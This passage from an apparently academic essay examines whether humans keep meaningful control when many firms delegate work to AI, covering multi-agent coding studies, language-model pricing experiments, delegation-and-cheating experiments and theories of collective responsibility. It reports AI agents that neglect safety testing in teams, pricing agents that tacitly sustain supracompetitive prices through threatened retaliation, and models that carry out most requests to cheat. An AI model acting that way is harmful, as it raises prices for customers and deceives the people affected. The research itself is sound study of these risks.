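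Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 when the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. I would treat the exact figure with some caution, because another Claude model judged the behaviours from transcripts after learning how each run had turned out. The explanation also worked less well for the news recommender.

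Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including group chats and having agents review each other's work. The manager got better results by naming one coder safety lead, with authority to change any file, which raised the average sepsis score by 26 points. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they did no more testing than before. Using both raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy, although it only partly closed the gap for one model on the news task.

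This shows that tracking can fail in a group even when every member has the same aim. The same model that protected patients when it had the whole job often failed to protect them when it had only one of eight parts. The safety lead fits the rule that responsibility requires authority and ability, but it is not evidence about tracing, because the lead is another AI agent. The hundred firms also have no manager who could appoint one.

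### Language models that set prices

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied competing sellers, which also have no manager. Each simulated market had four firms, and each firm had a language model that set its price in each of 200 periods. The models could not communicate, and their only instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The product cost 1 to make. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single period, they all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. If they act together as a monopolist, they charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each.

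Lee ran each mix of models 20 times and measured the results on an index where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. All four models were the cheapest their makers offered, and they used little or no step-by-step reasoning.

| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of the unmixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | |
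| GPT only | −0.15 | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 |

GPT's negative score reflects high prices, not low ones. Its average price was 2.62, so high that many customers stopped buying. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the firms also got stuck at too high a price, their opening price of 3.00. Customers in those runs paid far more than a monopolist would have charged, while the firms earned less than half of what they would have made by competing. In their notes, the models described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. It is hard to say whose reasons such a market tracks, since it harms both buyers and sellers.

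The mixed markets suggest that we can't predict how a combination will behave from its parts, but this evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. There were few runs, and none of the differences between a mixed market and its unmixed counterparts remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices depended on how a firm connected the model to the market, as well as on the choice of model. Agents that set a new price every period after reading the full history of prices, including their rivals', could keep prices high when they competed with each other. Agents that updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a competition authority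 needs to examine more than the model and its instructions. I think there is also a limit to what a conscientious firm can do by itself, because the same settings can produce different prices against different rivals.

There is also good evidence that collusion between AI agents is fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two identical, patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one of them cared only about short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. Prices also fell as sellers were added, from 36% above the competitive level with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. Real markets often have more sellers than this, and sellers who differ in more ways.

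Having many firms protects customers from high prices, but in the layoff model it makes over-automation worse. Sellers can keep prices high only if they avoid undercutting one another, which gets harder as their number grows. In the layoff model, the harm comes from firms failing to hold back from automating. A regulator who broke up a few large companies to prevent high prices might therefore increase over-automation.

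### How margins can rise without an instruction

When every firm in Lee's market charges the monopoly price, one firm can raise its profit for a period from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. But if its rivals respond by charging the competitive price from then on, it earns 0.34 + 9 × 0.08 = 1.06 over ten periods, compared with 10 × 0.20 = 2.00 if it had held its price. An agent that aims only for long-run profit can therefore have a reason to keep prices high if it expects retaliation, even if nobody tells it to collude or mentions its rivals.

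In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in 42 runs of 300 periods each. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and they reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were substantially higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, though neither version would look suspicious to a manager.

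The agents wrote plans, some of which warned against starting a price war. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with one of these warnings, and let the agent continue. The agent then set higher prices, so the warnings were at least part of the cause of the high prices. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

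Retaliation may not fully explain the high prices. In Lee's markets, prices stayed high largely because the agents had stopped changing them. Claude and Gemini cut their prices after about half of new undercuts in the first 30 periods, but after only about a fifth of them later on.

Simpler programs had produced similar results years earlier. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. In simulated markets, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. Some economists doubted that firms would use Q-learning this way because its training is long and costly. Language models come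 already trained, which mostly removes this obstacle.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence predates the use of language models to set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Public records didn't show which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this criterion.

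Stations that expect to do well might be more likely to buy software, so simply comparing stations with and without it could mislead. The researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for encouragement from its headquarters, which should be less tied to conditions at any one station. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report that adoption raised margins (price less fuel cost) by about 15%. Stations without local competitors saw no such increase. In markets with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station had adopted, and did not rise otherwise.

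This is a real aggregate outcome, because one owner's software did not raise margins in these small markets and no owner could decide whether the others would buy it. But unlike the hundred firms, the owners gained from the result and might well have voted for it. Motorists paid the higher margins, and the software responded to their interests only insofar as those interests limited what they would buy.

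The researchers inferred adoption from prices and did not know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. They had no direct evidence of collusion, although stations in fully automated markets became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, as the retaliation explanation predicts. There is not even this much evidence on pricing by language models, which Keppo and colleagues note is too recent to have produced public data at scale.

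### Whether people own what they delegate

Tracing requires someone who understands that others may hold them answerable for what a system does. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence about this. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned more by reporting higher numbers, up to six cents a roll. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them, using one of three methods to delegate the task. The first experiment had 597 participants and the second had 801, with very similar results.

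| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting themselves | 95% |
| Writing exact rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train it | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The last figure may be exaggerated because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the pattern also held on a continuous measure of cheating. Köbis and colleagues favour the explanation that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. If so, the participants met the tracing condition as worded, since they could easily have worked out what the machine would do and who would be to blame. But the dial seems to have weakened their motivation to prevent a bad result, and tracing was supposed to secure that motivation too. This weakening is an inference, because the researchers asked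 about moral emotions and got no clear answer.

Instructions to AI need not be vague. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for cheating, and they asked machines for it no more often than they asked humans. But the machines were more obedient. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents fully carried out about 25–40% of requests to cheat, even though refusing cost them money, while language models fully carried out about 60–95%. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Employees who refuse bad orders are one way an organisation responds to moral reasons, and a firm that replaces its staff with obedient software loses that check even if its managers are no worse than before.

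Delegation can also help people cooperate. In an experiment reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six had to pay enough into a common fund over ten rounds or face a 90% chance of losing whatever money they had left. Of the groups that played for themselves, 8 of 12 succeeded, compared with 13 of 15 groups that chose simple programs to play for them. With so few groups, the difference could be luck, but the proposed explanation makes sense, which is that people who have committed to a program can't stop contributing halfway through. It also helped that everyone knew the target and the risk from the start, which the firms in the threshold example might not.

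### How much people delegate

Most figures on how much people delegate to AI come from AI companies and describe their own products. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. In its January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic found that just over half of conversations in its chat product were collaborative, while full automation dominated when customers' software called the model directly.

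Anthropic probably delegates far more work to AI than most firms do. In June 2026 the company said Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September the share was over 90%. That month, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but if it is roughly right, AI at Anthropic is taking over some decisions about what work to do, as well as how to do it.

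Figures for pricing are much vaguer. Fish and colleagues cite a finding that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, but this measures hiring rather than how many prices AI sets. Chat transcripts also no longer fully show how people use AI, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in June.

None of these figures measures control, because a company could delegate 90% of its coding and still be able to cancel any project. The hundred firms could also lose control of their shared pool of workers by delegating only one kind of task.

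### What each kind of evidence can show

Simulations let researchers rerun the same situation with one thing changed, as a test of tracking requires. But the researchers also choose the resource, the number of agents and what counts as a good result. Field data come from real sellers and customers, but researchers have to guess who adopted what and why. Experiments with people can show how an interface changes behaviour, though how people cheat for a few cents per die roll may not predict how a finance director behaves.

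None of the studies covered here measures human control of a whole economy, and it isn't obvious how one could. A researcher would need to observe people choosing a different economy-wide outcome, such as fewer automated jobs, and then check whether it happened. The closest test might be to compare a country that taxed automation with a similar neighbour that didn't. Even then, firms could move work across the border, which would make the tax look more or less effective at home than it was.

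## Whether anyone understands and answers for the combined outcome

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys a system understands what it might do and knows that others would hold them to account for it. After a self-driving car crashes, investigators can look for such a person. It is less obvious where to look when the outcome is a shortage of experienced workers, which nobody designs or operates.

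### Who could foresee it

In the threshold version of the hundred-firm example, the pool of experienced workers collapses once 60 firms delegate. Suppose four AI developers each supply 25 of the firms. If 15 of each developer's customers delegate, the total reaches 60 and the pool collapses, but each developer knows only about its own 15. A deploying firm knows its own plans and perhaps which jobs its competitors advertise. A regulator could add up the figures, and an economist could explain what they imply, if someone had a decent estimate of the threshold.

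A general has to understand a lot to use even one autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what the general would have to consider beforehand. It includes the weapon's range and explosive power, whether it can obey the laws of war in the place where it would be used, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. A chief executive could work through a similar list for an AI system and still learn nothing about the combined outcome, because every item concerns the firm's own system.

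On the other hand, the condition only requires someone to be in a position to understand the "possible effects" of using the system. Read literally, it is very easy to meet, since anyone who follows the news knows that AI might reduce the number of entry-level jobs. A more useful standard would require someone to know roughly how likely the outcome is and what it depends on. Some regulators and economists could probably meet that standard.

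People can know that a harm is likely without knowing their own part in it. In the harsh version, where each delegation costs every firm 0.2, a firm's own part is the same whatever the others do, so the firm could know its part without knowing how many others delegate. In the threshold version, it would have to know the total number of delegations almost exactly. A firm that forecasts between 55 and 90 delegations can conclude that a collapse is likely, but not whether its own delegation will be harmless, decisive or redundant.

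*Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* describes an energy company's chief executive who doesn't know that a new strategy will release billions of tonnes of avoidable carbon dioxide. Ignorance plausibly excuses people who could not have known better, but this executive could presumably have asked the company's engineers. In the threshold example, there is nobody to ask, because the answer depends on what 99 other firms are about to decide.

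Some people who deploy AI see the larger pattern. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this as evidence that the pattern isn't hidden. Firms in their model cut staff even with perfect foresight, so the problem doesn't depend on ignorance.

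### Who would expect to answer for it

Someone must also understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of the outcome. A company can expect anger from the people it lays off, but it is less clear whether it should expect anger about a shortage or slump it could not have prevented.

*Being implicated* gives a reason to think people should sometimes answer for a combined outcome that none of them could have prevented alone. An earthquake traps a man under a beam. Three passersby, unaware of one another, hear his cries and walk on because the site looks dirty and the weather is unpleasant. Moving the beam would have taken two people, so no single passerby could have saved him. Yet indignation at each of them over his death seems fitting. If all three had responded as they should, they would have found each other and rescued him.

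This verdict depends largely on how poor the passersby's excuses were. A firm whose refusal would cost it 10 units and help nobody has a much better excuse than bad weather. The passersby at the beam would also have ended up working together if each had taken the problem seriously, but the firms would not automatically do so.

Duijf (2018), in *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation*, looks for fault in such cases by examining how each person reasoned. In one example, each member of a three-person hiring committee votes for a different candidate. The chair's choice, Alice, wins the tie and turns out to be a bad appointment. Malcolm, a member who voted for Bill, may be to blame if he unreasonably didn't care whether Alice won, had no good grounds for expecting another member to back Bill, or should have realised that he could vote for the third candidate. A firm could likewise be at fault for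 not caring about the supply of trained workers, carelessly assuming that competitors would keep training them, or never considering whether to delegate only part of the work. But a firm could avoid all three mistakes and still delegate.

The people who suffer may also have nobody in particular to confront. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* quotes an observation that those who contribute most to a systemic risk are usually not the ones it harms most. The paper places the wrong in building up risks that vulnerable people have to bear, rather than in the eventual harm. The hundred firms at least harm themselves, but in a real economy many of the losers would be young applicants who never dealt with most of the firms involved.

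### Deployers and forecasters

These are the usual positions, though some people occupy more than one of them.

| | What they could know about the combined outcome | What they would expect to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | How many of its own customers delegate | Faults in its product |
| Deploying firm | Little, unless it follows the forecasts | What its own systems do |
| Regulator | The total, if it can demand the figures | Enforcing the existing rules |
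| Economist | The total and its likely effects | The quality of the forecast |

Firms answer for the AI systems they deploy but mostly don't see the combined outcome, and the forecasters who do see it don't deploy any systems. This looks like the 2018 example in which programmers knew a weapon's limits and commanders accepted responsibility for its use, but no one person did both.

Comparing an economist who predicts a shortage of trained workers to a programmer who helped make a weapon is misleading. The weapon's behaviour could be traced to the programmer, among others. The economist does not count under the tracing condition, however good the prediction is, because the economist has not made or deployed anything.

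The more important difference is that the weapons case mainly lacked knowledge in the right place, while the economic case also lacks anyone with authority over the result. A better-trained commander could keep the weapon away from places where it makes mistakes, or not use it at all. Briefing a firm would change much less, because a chief executive who read every forecast and accepted some of the blame would have both kinds of awareness but still control only one company.

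### A group that holds the parts between them

Perhaps "at least one human" is too narrow, and several people could meet the condition together. Miller (2025) defends a form of collective responsibility for autonomous weapons that might allow this. On this account, people act jointly when each intentionally does their part and correctly believes that together they will achieve a shared end. It must also be true that none of them would have that end if the others did not. Each is then individually responsible for the outcome, jointly with the others.

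In Miller's example, an analyst studies drone video and judges that a man is planting a bomb. An operator relies on that judgement and fires. The operator would not fire without the analyst's report, and the analyst would not send it without expecting the operator to act on it. Their shared end is that the man should die if, and only if, they know he is planting a bomb. The analyst has the knowledge and the operator takes the action, but the shared end connects them. The original condition requires a single person, but this connection seems good enough for tracing, since insisting on one person would disqualify many competent teams.

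Economists and firms have no such connection. An economist may publish a warning hoping that firms will hold back, while the firms delegate for their own reasons. The firms are not acting jointly with each other either. Each delegates to earn 10 units and would do so whether or not the others did, so their decisions are not interdependent. None of them is aiming for the collapse.

Calling them a group does not help much. According to *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, a random collection of people has no responsibility beyond what its members have individually. Duijf similarly concludes that when people compete and reason only about their own interests, the group cannot be responsible for an outcome unless some member is. Both conclusions allow for nobody being responsible.

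Joint responsibility would work if the parties set up something to be jointly responsible for. Suppose the firms, a regulator and some economists agree to keep at least 41 firms training beginners. The economists report the numbers, the regulator assigns the places, and the firms comply because they expect the others to. The outcome would then be traceable to people who understand it, answer for it and have some control over it. But that control would come from the agreement. Reinterpreting "at least one human" to include groups, without such an agreement, would not change what the firms do.

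### Whoever made the rules

Tracing an outcome to the people who set the rules has good precedent. Mecacci and colleagues, writing about traffic, say that a policymaker who regulated a system's deployment might count as one of its controllers, even if they were far from any particular car. Miller says that people have joint control over laws and rules of engagement because they make them together.

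*Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after the software failed to brake in time and the human operator did not intervene. The trial found only the operator liable. American transport safety officials also named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause, and Abbink and colleagues think the state regulator arguably bears some responsibility too. Blaming only the operator would have left out people who had more time to think and more power to change things.

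Rule-makers seem even more relevant where competition leaves firms with few good options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a case in which a captain will have all his prisoners shot unless Jim selects one to die. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, because he created the choice. A firm that must delegate or lose money is a little like Jim. However, the captain set up the dilemma deliberately and could easily end it, while most legislators inherited the market they regulate and may never have voted on anything about training beginners. They allowed the outcome rather than arranging it, though that may still be a serious failure.

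One solution is to give someone responsibility for the combined outcome. Miller argues that redesigning institutional roles can close responsibility gaps, because a new role can give its holder moral duties that nobody had before. For example, a government could appoint a commissioner for entry-level work who answers to parliament for shortages.

Whether this would restore control depends on the commissioner's powers. Abbink and colleagues point out that the law can't declare someone to be in control just because it would be convenient to hold them accountable. The person must already meet some independent standard of control. A commissioner who could only publish reports would be blamed for outcomes they couldn't control. Suppose instead that the commissioner can halt further delegation, but gets the figures three months late. If ten more firms delegate each month, the latest figure will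 be 30 on the day the sixtieth firm delegates and the pool collapses. To prevent this, the commissioner would have to call a halt when the figures showed 29, and would need to know the threshold and the trend well enough to justify it.

This is still the most promising of the repairs, because a public authority might have the understanding, the duty and the power that tracing is supposed to bring together. But the power has to exist, and someone has to be willing to use it. Rules that nobody has reconsidered since AI arrived don't put anyone in control of what firms now do under them.

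### Answering without fault

Baum and colleagues propose a kind of responsibility, called strict moral answerability, that does not require anyone to have done wrong. An answerable person owes an explanation of their reasons, which is different from deserving blame. They might justify what happened by showing that it was not wrong, or excuse it by admitting a fault that it would be unfair to blame them for. Answerability is "strict" in roughly the sense that some criminal offences are, because it does not require intention, recklessness or negligence.

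The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, so no one can answer for an unforeseeable harm. Baum and colleagues reply by distinguishing the opportunity to prevent a particular harm from the opportunity to take precautions against harms of that kind. Suppose a secretary agent leaks a confidential draft in an exchange that nothing in the agent's record suggested was risky. Its principal had no chance to stop that particular leak, but she had a chance to take precautions against leaks in general when she wrote the agent's instructions, and protecting confidential work was part of her role. She therefore owes the injured colleague an answer, even if her precautions were reasonable.

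Strict answerability is attractive for economy-wide delegation because fault may be hard to find, yet every firm had a chance to think about the shared pool of workers before it delegated. But strict answerability removes only the need for fault. The firm's role must still include guarding against that type of harm, and the firm must have had an earlier opportunity to take meaningful precautions. A firm has some duty to watch what its own systems do, but it is doubtful that an ordinary firm has a duty to protect the whole industry's supply of experienced workers. In the threshold version, no precaution it could take alone would protect that supply once 60 others had delegated.

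A large AI developer might be a better candidate. If one developer supplied 80 of the hundred firms, it would know that the total was heading past 60, and it could slow its sales. That looks like an opportunity for precaution, although its customers might go to a competitor. Whether the developer also has the relevant duty depends on what we think such a company's role is. Baum and colleagues had a single principal in mind, so they might not accept this extension of their view.

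Miller makes a related argument that does rely on fault. If authorities deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that its effects are unpredictable, they are morally responsible for any unjust harm it causes. They cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have predicted the details. The argument is harder to apply to firms, because a firm's own system may be entirely predictable even when the combined outcome is not.

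Even if all 100 firms were strictly answerable, each could tell the people affected that the others were delegating and that refusing would have cost it money without saving the pool. That might be a good justification in every case, and the collapse would still happen. The secretary agent's principal has control as well as answerability because it can revise the agent's instructions, whereas each firm can revise only the instructions of its own systems.

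Baum and colleagues recognise the difference: they describe the aim of meaningful human control as closing a "control gap" by building systems with an acceptable level of risk, rather than finding someone to blame. They advise postponing high-risk uses. Applied to the whole economy, this would mean every firm waiting until somebody could oversee the combined outcome, which might be good advice if they all took it. A firm that waited alone would give up its 10 units and have little or no effect.

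Requiring firms to explain their effect on training might help indirectly. They would need to measure that effect, and a regulator could use the figures to anticipate a shortage. But the regulator would then be the one exercising control, and only if it acted on the figures.

### When everyone was warned

A widely predicted outcome seems to meet the tracing condition too easily. If the warnings are public, thousands of people who deploy AI can understand what may happen and that the public will be angry with companies that ignored the warnings. At least one of them therefore has both kinds of understanding. In the layoff model, firms automate more than is good for them even if they all have both. It would be very strange to conclude that the resulting slump was traceable, and stranger still that a government could make an outcome more traceable just by warning everyone about it.

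The best reply is that tracing was never meant to require only understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also wanted it to secure people "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes, although their formal condition leaves this out. Mecacci and colleagues similarly include the capacity to steer the system where its design requires that. A critic could fairly object that this reply revises the condition after seeing what it permits. But the stricter condition fits the stated purpose much better and rules out the powerless junior engineer.

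On that version, the layoff model fails. All the owners have a motive to prevent the slump, but no single owner can. Each could automate less at their own firm, but has no financial motive to do so. One or two conscientious owners would make little difference. More warnings would help only if they reached someone who could change the total, either a public authority with real powers or enough of the firms acting together.

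## Whether people who can each refuse to delegate can also stop together

If enough firms acting together could prevent the collapse, it may seem that people lose nothing by delegating. They chose to start, so they can choose to stop. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Everyone who delegates to AI does so voluntarily.
2. Anyone who delegates voluntarily can take the task back.
3. If each of them can take it back, all of them can.
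4. So humans still control the outcome.

This argument works well enough for one person with one assistant. For an economy, its weakest step is from "each person can refuse to delegate" to "everyone can stop together", but the first two premises also have problems.

### Delegating because everyone else does

In the harsh version of the example, suppose 99 firms have delegated and the last one is deciding. It ends up with −10 if it delegates too and −19.8 if it refuses. It is not obvious that we should call its choice voluntary.

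Robert Nozick, whose theory of knowledge lies behind the tracking condition, would call the firm's choice voluntary. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that other people can leave someone with poor options without making that person's choice involuntary, provided they acted within their rights. The other 99 firms had a right to buy software. Serena Olsaretti objected in 1998 that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because every alternative is unacceptable, whether or not anyone wronged them.

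Suppose a firm goes bankrupt if its result falls below −15. It can refuse to delegate and survive as long as no more than 75 others delegate, but after that it must delegate or close. On Olsaretti's view, the same decision can be voluntary for the early firms and involuntary for the late ones. The early firms did not need to delegate to survive. A firm that delegates when nobody else has raises its result from 0 to 9.8, which is ordinary profit-seeking.

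The first premise is roughly true of many firms but doubtful for those that lag behind. It also covers only those who delegate. The young applicants who can't find a first job never delegated anything, and firms can't consent for them. The firms' choices therefore can't show that humans in general are in control.

### Taking the work back

A firm can go back to its old methods soon after it buys an AI system, but this is much harder after five years. By then, many of the people who did the work have left, those who stayed are out of practice, and customers expect prices and delivery times that the firm can't meet without the AI.

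There is some evidence that skills fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) followed doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found growths in about 28% of patients before its introduction and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. A firm that has dismissed its specialists is in a worse position to stop using AI than these centres, which still employed their doctors and had them do some examinations unaided.

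The cost of going back also makes the firm less responsive to reasons. In the original example, a firm stops delegating once its own delegation harms it by more than 10. If rehiring and retraining cost the equivalent of another 5, it continues until the harm exceeds 15. Nothing physically prevents the firm from taking the work back, but it now needs a stronger reason to do so.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci instead sees delegation as a way to gain control. In a passage quoted in van de Poel and Sand's *Responsibility beyond Control* (2023), he argues that "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it", because software is better at controlling things than we are. For example, we let the car drive because we want more control over road safety. He calls this a paradox, but it is less puzzling because the control we give up and the control we gain are over different things. The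 passenger gives up control of the steering wheel to gain control over whether she arrives alive, which she cares about far more.

This is a good objection to counting every delegation as a loss of control. A firm whose AI keeps its shelves stocked may well control its business better than before, and taking the work back would reduce that control. But Di Nucci's point is about the outcome the delegator has in mind. All 100 firms could gain control over their own output this way while the supply of experienced workers, which none of them had in mind, shrank. The passenger also keeps the power to choose the destination and get out. If she lost that power, she would still be safer, but it would be odd to say she had more control.

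### Cohen's locked room

The third premise relies on an inference from what each person can do to what all can do together, and such inferences often fail. For example, any customer can withdraw her savings from a bank today, but the bank would run out of money if all its customers tried.

The best-known philosophical treatment is G. A. Cohen's "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), which is about whether workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour. Cohen conceded that most workers seemed individually able to avoid it, since immigrants had arrived in Britain with very little and set up shops. But the economy had room for only so many shopkeepers, so workers could not all escape this way.

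Cohen compared the workers to ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them can pick it up and leave, but the door lets only one person through and then locks for good. If nobody else tries to leave, each of the ten is free to do so, yet they cannot all leave. Cohen called this collective unfreedom. Ehring (2020) explains in *Are Workers Forced to Work?* that this let Cohen accept part of both sides of the dispute, since workers are forced collectively even though they need not be forced individually. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* presents the room as a challenge to the common assumption that a society's freedom is just the sum of its members' freedoms, since adding up the ten individual freedoms seems to miss that nine people are stuck.

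The hundred firms can all refuse to delegate at the same time, and each does better the more the others refuse. By Cohen's definition, they are collectively free to refuse, unlike the workers he compares to people in a room, who can leave only while few do. But refusing is against each firm's own interest, and that problem needs a different remedy from a lack of collective freedom.

Cohen's structure does appear in two other parts of the example, and one of them is the profit from delegating. A firm profits from delegating only if fewer than 50 firms delegate, so each firm is free to profit this way, but all 100 are not free to do so together.

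Reversing delegation is the more serious case. Suppose that all 100 firms delegated years ago and that enough experienced workers remain to staff 30 of them. Any firm that regrets its decision can hire these workers and return to the old way of working, as long as fewer than 30 others do the same. If all 100 try, 70 will fail. Each firm can therefore reverse its decision, but they cannot all do so, for exactly the reason Cohen gives. The firms were collectively free to refuse at the start but have become collectively unfree to reverse, even though no one has barred them from doing so.

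### What "they can stop together" might mean

Even before it becomes too late to reverse, people can disagree about whether the firms are able to stop. This is partly because "they can do it together" has at least three meanings:

- Some combination of acts open to the members would bring the result about.
- The group would succeed if its members tried.
- The group can do it given what its members expect of one another.

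The combination sense is very weak. Ten strangers standing in front of a safe can open it in this sense, because some sequence of button presses would work. But none of them knows the sequence, so they would almost certainly fail if they tried.

The passersby who ignored the man under the beam could have saved him, in the sense that they would have succeeded if they had tried. But given their expectations, they may have lacked the ability, because each passerby thought himself alone.

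"A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability" (Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, 2007) formally defines joint ability for teams of agents with incomplete knowledge. They point out that a single agent only needs to know a working plan, but a team may have several working plans that are incompatible, and it can fail because its members follow different ones. For example, when a phone call cuts out, either person can restore it by calling back while the other waits. If both call, they get an engaged tone, and if both wait, nothing happens.

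In the threshold version, any 41 firms can prevent the collapse by refusing, so an enormous number of plans would work. Every firm would rather be among the 59 that delegate and gain 10. In the harsh version, the obvious plan is for every firm to refuse, but no firm has a financial reason to do so.

| | Harsh version | Threshold version |
|---|---|---|
| Would some combination of acts work? | Yes, if all 100 refuse | Yes, if any 41 refuse |
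| Would the firms succeed if they all tried? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they do it given what they expect of one another? | No, since refusing costs a firm 9.8 whatever it expects | Only if 41 firms each expect to be needed |

To explain why all three polluters of the lake are to blame, van de Poel and Sand suggest that a weak sense of ability might be enough. It requires only that a person's act would make a difference in at least one scenario. They admit that this may be too weak even for blame. It is certainly too weak to show that people can stop, because every firm would make a difference if exactly 59 others delegated.

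A defender of the "nothing is lost" argument might say that the first two senses concern ability and the last concerns willingness. A smoker who could quit but prefers not to has not lost control of his smoking, and perhaps the firms likewise don't want to stop.

All 100 firms want to stop together, since each would rather that everyone refused to delegate than that everyone delegated. More willpower would not help them, as it might help a smoker trying to quit, because a firm that refuses alone only makes itself worse off. The firms have no reason to expect each other to refuse, and no firm can create one by changing its own mind. To judge whether people control an aggregate outcome, we therefore need a sense of "can" that takes into account what they expect each other to do.

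Human control depends partly on institutions and habits. A hundred firms that have never met may be unable to jointly stop delegating to AI, but a trade association and a history of keeping agreements may make it possible.

### A pact of 51 firms

Suppose some firms in the harsh version sign a pact not to delegate, and all the others delegate. The table gives the results for pacts of different sizes.

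| Firms in the pact | Result for a member | Result for an outsider | Result for a member who breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.8 | −9.8 | −10 |
| 50 | −10 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 51 | −9.8 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 75 | −5 | +5 | +4.8 |
| 100 | 0 | – | +9.8 |

In a pact of 50, each member gets exactly what it would have got under full delegation. With 51 members, only 49 firms delegate, so each member loses 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 instead of 10. This is the smallest pact that makes its members better off, and it doesn't need everyone's consent.

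The pact cuts the firms' combined loss from 1,000 to 490, but outsiders receive 98% of the benefit. Each member gains only 0.2, while each outsider gains 10.2, so every firm would prefer that others form the pact. A member that breaks it goes from −9.8 to 0, a gain of 9.8. This gain is the same for a pact of any size, so adding members never removes the temptation to break it.

A binding pact solves this by definition, but someone has to enforce it. The members might be able to do so themselves by threatening to abandon the pact if anyone breaks it. Suppose that these results recur every year, and that after a breach the other members keep to the pact for one more year and then all delegate.

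- In the pact of 100, a cheat gains 9.8 in the first year and then loses 10 in each later year, so by the end of the second year it is already worse off than if it had stayed.
- In the pact of 51, a cheat also gains 9.8 in the first year. But after that it has only gone from −9.8 to −10, a loss of 0.2 a year, so it would take another 49 years for the breach to stop paying.

A pact that includes everyone can more or less enforce itself if its members can see what the others are doing and care about the future, but a pact of a bare majority needs courts or some other outside power to enforce it.

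Stopping together is easier in the threshold version. If exactly 41 firms refuse, each gets 0, and any firm that left would cause the collapse and get −10. No firm has a reason to leave, so they need no enforcement, only a way to settle which 41 will refuse. If 42 refuse, though, one can safely leave and gain 10. If two leave, each believing it is the spare, they cause the collapse.

Even when each person can refuse to delegate, whether they can stop together depends on the kind of harm, how many people join, and whether they can watch each other.

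### AI companies that want to slow down

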